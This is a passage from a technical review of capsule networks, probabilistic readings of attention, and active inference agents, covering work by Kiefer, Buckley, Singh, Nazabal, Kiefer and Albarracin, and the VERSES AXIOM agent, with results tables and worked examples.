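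Predictions of different lengths need a further assumption. Gabbur, Bilkhu and Movellan (2021), in *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation*, link each prior to the lengths of the corresponding vectors. In the version that Chedid sets out, the prior is proportional to exp(‖ûᵢⱼ‖² / 2s²), which cancels the unwanted term. A prior that favours long vectors seems arbitrary for words, but it makes some sense for capsules, where length represents presence. The preference is weak, since with s² = 1, a prediction of length 1 has only 1.65 times the prior probability of one with length 0.

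In this model, the attention weights are posterior probabilities. The prior is the probability that a whole is the parent before the part is generated, and the attention weight is that probability given the part. Kiefer's equation in effect uses the posterior in place of the prior. One can still use the von Mises–Fisher distribution, but for the probability of a part given its parent whole. If the parts are unit vectors, replacing each Gaussian with a von Mises–Fisher distribution that has the same κ for every whole makes the posterior a softmax of κ times the dot products.

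The averaging step also has a probabilistic meaning. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (2026) models an observation as one of a fixed set of points plus Gaussian noise. Expected squared error is lowest when the original point is estimated by averaging all the points, weighted by their posterior probabilities. For a part with two equally likely parents, this estimate falls between the two predictions, so it is a poor guide to the parse tree even when it is the best estimate of the pose.

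### Two models with inference included

In the generative model of Smith and colleagues, the choice of parent depends only on the wholes. Each part has a selection variable that indicates its parent, which is whole i with probability proportional to ρᵢtᵢ. Here ρᵢ is a learned affinity between the whole and the part, and tᵢ is 1 if the whole is in the image and 0 otherwise, so an absent whole is never chosen. If two faces are present with affinities of 3 and 1, their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. The model then determines whether the part is present and draws its pose from a Gaussian around the pose that the chosen whole predicts.

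The model from Smith's group also includes a dummy parent, which is always present and accounts for clutter. Without one, a softmax over real wholes has to assign each part to one of them even if none fits. Kiefer and colleagues recognise this problem but expect training to solve it by shrinking the matrices between capsules that have no constant relationship.

Smith and colleagues infer the causes of an image by maximising a lower bound on its log probability, which is the same as minimising free energy. They sum over the possible parents exactly, replace the yes-or-no presence variables with continuous ones, and mostly use a single best guess for each pose. They trained the model on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. A linear classifier got 65 percent right using the model's top-level presences and poses, compared with 34 percent using a variational autoencoder,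 a common type of generative network that has no explicit poses.

However, training on rotated digits made the model worse at separating the classes. It used different templates to draw the same stroke at different angles, so a digit no longer consisted of the same parts each time. An earlier capsule autoencoder from Hinton's group had the same weakness.

Nazabal and colleagues supply the shapes in advance, so they can test inference separately from learning. Their scenes contain the corners of up to two squares and one triangle, with each shape moved, rotated and scaled at random. The algorithm alternates between estimating each shape's pose from the points assigned to it and reassigning the points according to how well each shape predicts them. Routing by agreement follows from this model, and the same calculation produces the part's vote for the pose of the whole.

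They compare two versions of the model. An ordinary Gaussian mixture requires only that each point comes from one corner. The stricter version also requires that each corner accounts for no more than one point. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each method recovered everything correctly, at three levels of noise:

| Method | No noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule autoencoder | 37 | 14 | 3 |
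| Ordinary mixture | 18 | 17 | 13 |
| Mixture with one point per corner | 66 | 60 | 38 |
| Search from pairs of points | 100 | 96 | 84 |

Giving each part a single parent is far from sufficient on this task, because the ordinary mixture can still use two points for the same corner. Forbidding this more than triples its accuracy on scenes without noise. Kiefer's model avoids this problem because each lower capsule has its own matrix for each whole and so can fill only one position in it. But fixed connections have a drawback, which Nazabal and colleagues point out in criticising Smith's model. When a letter A moves, its strokes appear in different places and activate different stroke capsules, so the connections have to depend on the letter's pose.

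The most accurate method was a search that takes two points, works out where a shape containing them would be, and checks whether the remaining corners are there. The variational method did better on faces. With the facial features already detected, it assigned every feature correctly in all scenes with two or three faces and in 94 percent of those with five. The search assigned all features correctly, but reconstructed the faces' appearance less accurately unless it had an extra inference step. In *Inference and Learning for Generative Capsule Models* (2023), the same group added a method for learning the object models.

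### Attention as inference about connections

Buckley, who co-wrote the paper with Kiefer, returned to the subject with Ryan Singh of the University of Sussex. They treat the connections between vectors as unknown. A prior specifies which connections are possible, the dot products measure how well each one fits, and the softmax gives a posterior over them. Attention outputs the average of the values under that posterior.

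The single-parent constraint comes from a prior that connects each part to one whole, so the softmax runs over the wholes and they compete. If the prior instead connects each whole to one part, the softmax runs over the parts. Singh and Buckley use the part-to-one-whole prior to obtain slot attention, in which a small set of vectors called slots compete to account for the features of an image, so that each slot comes to represent an object. In their preprint *Attention* (2023), an earlier version of the work, they state that the slot attention update is equivalent to a step of expectation-maximisation on a Gaussian mixture.

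To give each part one parent, the softmax has to run over the wholes, as it already does in CapsNet. Slot attention does this while passing information upwards, from image features to objects. Attention therefore does not have to run from wholes to parts, though Kiefer's argument might suggest that it does.

Singh and Buckley also apply the idea to predictive coding networks. They assume that each unit has one parent, that all possible parents are equally likely beforehand, and that the unit's activity is Gaussian around the parent's prediction. This is the simpler mixture again, applied to single activities instead of pose vectors. The resulting updates weight each prediction error by a softmax of the negative squared errors. If a unit has an activity of 1 and its two possible parents predict 0.8 and 0, the squared errors are 0.04 and 1, and the weights are 0.72 and 0.28.

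These updates provide much of the inference method that Kiefer's paper lacks, though not for its exact equations. The evidence for the updates is theoretical. Singh and Buckley test two other changes to attention on small artificial problems, and they describe their approximation to the free energy as crude.

### Conjectures about transformers

Kiefer and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe attention in transformers and lead to better versions of it. One idea is that von Mises–Fisher distributions would handle angles correctly near 360 degrees, where Gaussian assumptions might fail. But attention compares vectors, not numerical angles. Unit vectors at 1 and 359 degrees have a dot product of 0.999, so ordinary attention already treats them as nearly identical.

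They also propose learning κ from data instead of fixing it at 1/√d. They say that the fixed value assumes a variance inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, but in the Gaussian mixture, κ = 1/√d corresponds to a variance of √d, which grows with the dimension. Learning a single κ would probably add little, because a transformer can already rescale every score through the learned matrices that produce its queries and keys. Learning a separate κ for each pair of vectors would change the model more substantially.

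Nguyen and colleagues tested a related model. They gave each position in a sequence several keys and learned how much weight each key should have, but kept the variance fixed. On three tasks with long inputs, their model averaged 61.6 percent with four attention heads, compared with 61.5 percent for a standard transformer with eight. A richer probability model can apparently save computation, though this does not show that learning κ would do the same.

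A transformer layer applies attention once, while routing repeats its update several times. Kiefer and colleagues' most ambitious conjecture is that deep transformers use their many layers to approximate iterative inference, and that a much smaller network might do as well by repeating its steps.

Recent theory supports the first half of this claim. In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) proved that each layer of a transformer with sigmoid activations carries out one round of belief propagation, an algorithm in which neighbouring variables combine their probabilities. With suitable weights, repeated passes through the same network give exact posterior probabilities on a tree. However, this tree has to be known in advance, and a capsule network has to discover it. In *Transformers as Unrolled Inference in Probabilistic Laplacian Eigenmaps*, Ravuri and Lawrence (2025) derived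 transformer layers as inference steps in a different model, which represents data in fewer dimensions. The derivation led them to subtract the identity matrix from the attention weights, which improved a language model and a simple vision transformer.

The claim about smaller networks needs a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison between one layer used many times and a stack of separately trained layers. Repetition can also do harm, as in the example with β = 1, where it gradually erased the difference between the two candidates. The vectors in a transformer can similarly become too alike, and Singh and Buckley note that the residual connections and feedforward layers around attention help prevent this.

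## From models of scenes to agents that plan and share beliefs

The models so far explain a single image. An active inference agent must also choose actions, so it needs more than a scene model. It needs dynamics, or probabilities for how each action changes the hidden causes; preferences, expressed as a probability distribution that favours the observations the agent should seek; and a set of policies, or sequences of actions, to choose between. Kiefer's capsule paper includes none of these and doesn't build an agent. Its scene model could still be a useful starting point, because moving a camera changes the objects' poses relative to the camera but not the objects themselves.

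### Expected free energy

An active inference agent ranks its policies by expected free energy, G, and favours those with low values. Kiefer and Albarracin (2022), in *Efficient search of active inference policy spaces using k-means*, write it for a policy π as

G(π) = Σₜ ( KL[ Q(oₜ|π) ‖ P(oₜ) ] + E[ H( P(oₜ|sₜ) ) ] )

Q(oₜ|π) is the probability the agent assigns to each observation at time t if it follows policy π, and P(oₜ) is its preference for that observation. The first term, often called risk, grows as the predicted observations differ more from the preferred ones. The second, called ambiguity, is the entropy of the observations given the hidden state sₜ, averaged over the states the agent expects. It measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the state.

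Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, rewrite the same quantity, G, in terms of expected value and expected information gain. Expected value is the average log preference for the outcomes. Expected information gain is how much the observations are expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about the hidden states. A lower G means a higher sum of the two.

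Suppose an agent has a preference of 0.9 for finding food and 0.1 for finding nothing. The first door has food behind it at random half the time. The second either always has food behind it or never does, and the agent considers these equally likely. The risk is 0.51 for both doors. The first door also has an ambiguity of 0.69, while the second has none, so G is 1.20 for the first and 0.51 for the second. The agent opens the second door because a single look will show whether food is always or never there.

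### Searching a large set of plans

An agent that chooses among four actions at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible policies, and each further step multiplies that number by four. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) describes this growth as a fundamental problem for classical active inference. Standard implementations score every policy, as *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) points out, so they fail on large problems.

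Kiefer and Albarracin's solution is to group similar policies and search only the most promising group. They first list all the policies and remove any that contain an impossible move. They then turn each policy into a vector, for example by counting how often each action occurs in it. If each letter stands for an action, the policies ABBC and BACC contain the same actions in slightly different numbers, so their vectors are 1.4 apart. The vector for BEDG is 2.4 from the one for ABBC and 2.8 from the one for BACC.

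Next, the k-means algorithm divides the vectors into k clusters. It assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The agent computes G for the policy closest to each centre, or averages G over a few policies sampled from each cluster. It then picks the best cluster and scores every policy in it.

If the clusters are about the same size, using 12 of them cuts the number of policies to score to roughly a twelfth. But when each extra step multiplies the number of policies by four, this reduction offsets fewer than two extra steps. The method also has to list every policy before clustering them, a bottleneck that Kiefer and Albarracin acknowledge but do not address.

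They tested the method on random networks of three to five nodes joined by one-way links with different costs. The agent had to take the cheapest route to a destination and stay there. They compared three kinds of vector: counts of the links in each route, the same counts plus the route's last node, and a list of how much each route differs from every other. The full paper in *Active Inference* gives the percentage of networks on which the agent found an optimal solution. These are the results with 12 clusters and three sampled policies per cluster:

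| Method | 3 nodes | 4 nodes | 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring every policy | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.4 |
| Link counts | 77.5 | 62.5 | 51.3 |
| Differences between routes | 80.0 | 72.5 | 61.5 |
| Link counts plus last node | 75.0 | 92.5 | 79.5 |

On the larger networks, the time to choose an action fell from about 1.2 seconds to 0.17 seconds. In their introduction, Kiefer and Albarracin promise accuracy comparable to an exhaustive search, but they later describe the results as "not in general impressive in terms of optimality". The second description fits better because, although chance can move a score by several points with about 40 networks of each size, it does not explain a drop from 97 to 80 percent.

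The method can miss the best plan when a good policy sits in a bad cluster. Suppose one cluster's representative has a G of 5 and another's has a G of 4. The agent searches the second cluster and finds a policy with a G of 3, but never evaluates the policy in the first cluster with a G of 1. This is a risk in route-finding because two routes can differ only in their last link, and only one may reach the destination. That may be why adding the last node to the vector helped on the larger networks. In one failure that Kiefer and Albarracin examined, the agent never left its starting point. The average G of each cluster poorly predicted the G of the policies inside it, and k-means had left one obvious group of policies without a centre.

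They also tried clustering only the policies that begin at the agent's current location, because the representatives of the full set sometimes included few or no policies the agent could follow. This lowered scores on the larger networks. The best score on five nodes fell from 79.5 to 61.5 percent, and the score for the vectors with the last node, under the same settings as in the table, fell to 12.8 percent.

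The task also uses only half of expected free energy. The agent always observes its exact location, so ambiguity is zero for every policy and there is nothing to learn by exploring. Kiefer and Albarracin add a separate term that penalizes each link, and agree that an active inference agent is more complex than a shortest-route problem needs.

### Translating one agent's beliefs into another's

Two agents can learn the same environment and still be unable to compare beliefs, because each has its own internal code. In *Relative representations for cognitive graphs*, Kiefer and Buckley (2023) tested a way to translate between these codes.

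A relative representation describes a data point by its similarities to a set of reference points, called anchors, rather than by its own coordinates. Suppose one network represents an image as (1, 0) and two anchors as (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The image's cosine similarities to the anchors are 0.8 and 0. A second network has learned the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, with the image at (0, 1) and the anchors at (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The coordinates differ, but the similarities are still 0.8 and 0. For the comparison to work, each anchor must stand for the same thing in both networks.

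Kiefer and Buckley applied this to clone-structured cognitive graphs, a model of how the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex might map space. The agent moves around a grid and sees one symbol at each location. The same symbol can appear in several places, so the model gives each symbol its own group of hidden states, called clones. Each clone can learn to represent that symbol in a different place. The agent learns which clone tends to follow which after each action. It can recover the layout of the grid from random walks alone, without receiving its coordinates.

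At each step, the agent's belief is a vector of probabilities over all the clones. Two agents trained in the same room usually assign different clones to the same location, so their vectors do not match. To rebuild agent B's beliefs from agent A's, Kiefer and Buckley use

M̂_B = softmax( M_A E_Aᵀ / T ) E_B

Each row of M_A is one of A's beliefs. E_A and E_B contain the two agents' beliefs at the same set of anchor moments, when they had followed corresponding walks. This is attention with A's beliefs as the queries, A's anchors as the keys and B's anchors as the values. The more A's current belief resembles one of A's anchors, the more weight B's matching anchor has in the result. The keys and values are the same vectors in the capsule model, but here they belong to different agents, which makes the operation a translation.

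The temperature T controls how selective the weights are, and low values worked best. With 5,000 anchors spread evenly over 48 locations, about 104 anchors fall at each one. If A is certain of its location, its belief might have a similarity of 1 with those 104 anchors and 0 with the rest. The matching anchors then receive 99.8 percent of the weight at T = 0.1 but only 5 percent at T = 1, which leaves the rebuilt belief spread over all the locations with a slight peak at the right one.

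Most of the experiments used rooms of 6 by 8 locations and 5,000 anchors, taken from different walks than the ones used for testing. Kiefer and Buckley ran 100 trials in each condition. They measured how often the most probable state in the rebuilt belief matched the most probable state in B's actual belief, and how similar the two belief vectors were overall. These results are for agents that inferred their location from observations alone:

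| Rooms | How the two rooms differ | Correct state (%) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | No difference | 89.4 | 0.99 |
| Isomorphic | Same grid, different symbols | 41.0 | 0.67 |
| Expanded, large to small | Each small-room location is a 2×2 block in the large room | 97.4 | 0.98 |
| Expanded, small to large | The same, translated in the other direction | 47.5 | 0.59 |
| Shifted | Overlapping slices of one wider room | 34.8 | 0.63 |
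| Landmark | Same perimeter, different interior | 34.1 | 0.52 |

A random guess among 48 locations would be right about 2 percent of the time, so the method recovers a good deal even in the hardest conditions. It also did better than a simpler method that matches the agents' states by their rank order in a single belief, which scored 3.4 percent in shifted rooms and 20.7 percent in landmark rooms.

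Performance falls in isomorphic rooms because the agents are uncertain about different things. If two corners of A's room have the same symbol, A may divide its belief between them. The corresponding corners of B's room may have different symbols, in which case B can tell them apart.

The landmark result may have a stricter limit. The formula can only mix beliefs that B held at the anchors, which in this condition are all on the perimeter. A clone-structured model gives zero probability to any clone whose symbol differs from the one the agent sees. If the perimeter symbols never appear inside the room, a rebuilt belief can never place B in the interior, which contains half of the 48 locations.

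When the agents also knew which actions they had taken, accuracy rose above 99 percent in most cases. In the shifted rooms, accuracy came close to that only with anchors from all locations, not just the overlapping ones. When actions are known, an agent assigns nearly all of its belief to one state, and Kiefer and Buckley note that the formula then works essentially as a lookup table. These scores therefore show that the two maps can be aligned, but they are weak evidence that the method can translate uncertain beliefs, which is harder and more useful.

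The agents also walk at random, without preferences or planning. Kiefer and Buckley leave belief sharing between active inference agents to future work. *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments* (2023) addresses planning. It uses a learned clone-structured graph as the generative model of an agent that ranks policies by expected free energy, and compares this agent with one that plans greedily.

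### A programme for sharing beliefs

Translating beliefs matters to a larger plan at VERSES. The capsule paper's four authors also helped write *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence*, a white paper that sets out a vision of AI for the next decade and beyond. In it, Friston and colleagues expect advanced AI to be a network of people and machines rather than one very capable system. The members would share parts of their generative models, which would give them a common frame of reference while each kept its own perspective. To enable this, they call for a shared "hyper-spatial modeling language" and a protocol for exchanging information.

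A shared language requires every agent to describe the world in the same terms from the start, whereas Kiefer and Buckley's learned translation lets each agent keep the code it has learned. But their method needs matched anchors, which the researchers supplied in the experiments. Agents in the field would need another way to establish that two experiences correspond, and a common language might provide one. The method also does not specify how B should combine a translated belief with its own. B should not simply adopt A's belief or, if both beliefs rest on the same observations, count that evidence twice.

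VERSES has pursued the language in a US patent that it applied for in July 2024. Kiefer is one of the 13 inventors, along with Albarracin, Buckley, Tschantz and Friston. In *Method and system for specifying an active inference based agent*, Petersen, Heins and colleagues (2025) claim a system that starts with a description in ordinary language. A large language model or similar software converts the description into vectors in a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the links between them, written in the company's Hyperspatial Modeling Language. An active inference agent then uses these vectors in its model, scores its policies by expected free energy and controls a device. The main claim covers the language and the planning but does not mention capsules, and it describes a design without testing how well it works.

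### Agents that see objects and act

Other researchers have built agents that combine object perception with active inference. *Embodied Object Representation Learning and Recognition*, by Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues at Ghent University, appeared in April 2022, five months before the capsule paper. They trained a separate neural network for each type of household object. Each network infers whether its object is in view, estimates the camera's pose relative to it, and predicts how the view would change if the camera moved. The agent identifies the object by a vote among the networks. If none recognises it, the agent can create a new network.

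In a later version, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Centric Scene Representations using Active Inference*, placed one to five objects on a simulated table and gave the agent a picture of one of them. The agent had to move its camera to where the picture was taken. It first isolates each object in its current image, estimates the object's pose, and updates its belief about the object's position on the table. It then samples 5,000 possible viewpoints and computes the expected free energy of each. A viewpoint scores well if it should show the target at the right size and pose, or if it should reveal where the target is. The camera moves up to 5 centimetres towards the best one. Scoring single viewpoints instead of sequences of moves avoids an explosion in the number of policies, but the agent cannot plan several views ahead.

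The agent succeeded in 69 percent of 500 scenes. A network trained on labelled object poses succeeded in 16.2 percent, and in 28.4 percent when the researchers added the same search for information about the target's position. The search therefore helped, but most of the agent's advantage came from the rest of the system. The main weakness is that the agent needs a separate network for each object type, which would be hard to extend to hundreds of types. The model does not divide objects into parts or use capsules, and the paper does not cite Kiefer's model.

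*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) describes VERSES's own agent, also called AXIOM, which learns to play simple video games using four mixture models instead of neural networks. The first model assigns each pixel to a slot that represents an object with a position, colour and size. The second sorts the objects into types. The third contains a set of simple motions, such as falling or bouncing, that all objects share. The fourth predicts an object's next motion and the reward from the object's state, the nearest other object and the player's action. AXIOM adds a component to a mixture when no existing component explains a new observation well, and every 500 frames it tries to merge components of the fourth model.

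AXIOM's slot model resembles the simpler Gaussian mixture that yields attention weights. It includes a single-parent constraint, because each pixel belongs to exactly one slot. But it has only one level, with slots explaining pixels directly, so AXIOM has no parse tree in which a face contains eyes.

To plan, AXIOM simulates between 64 and 512 possible futures and ranks them by expected reward plus expected information gain about its fourth model. The paper's formula gives information gain the opposite sign, probably a misprint, since the text describes the agent as seeking information.

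Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with two leading reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games that they designed themselves. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn a game. AXIOM beat both systems in six games, tied with the better one in two, and scored below both in Cross and Drive, although they write that its average reward was higher or on par in every game. Its advantage was sometimes very large, as in Hunt, where it scored 206 against 4 and 6. It also used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3.

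Some of these results come from versions of AXIOM with one feature removed:

| Game | Full AXIOM | Without merging | Without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −34 | −7 |
| Gold | 190 | 45 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 48 | 216 |

Removing information gain raised the average score in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that curiosity can lead the agent into informative situations where it loses points. A longer test might have favored exploration, but over 10,000 steps AXIOM's success seems to come more from its model of objects than from information gain, the part of expected free energy that distinguishes it from ordinary reward-seeking.

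AXIOM does not use capsules either, and it does not cite the capsule paper. Its connection to Kiefer is looser. Tschantz worked on both projects, and Heins and colleagues thank Kiefer for discussions about the architecture. They also cite Singh and Buckley's work on attention. They cite *Supervised structure learning* (2024), which Kiefer wrote with Friston and others, as a source for how AXIOM grows and simplifies its model.
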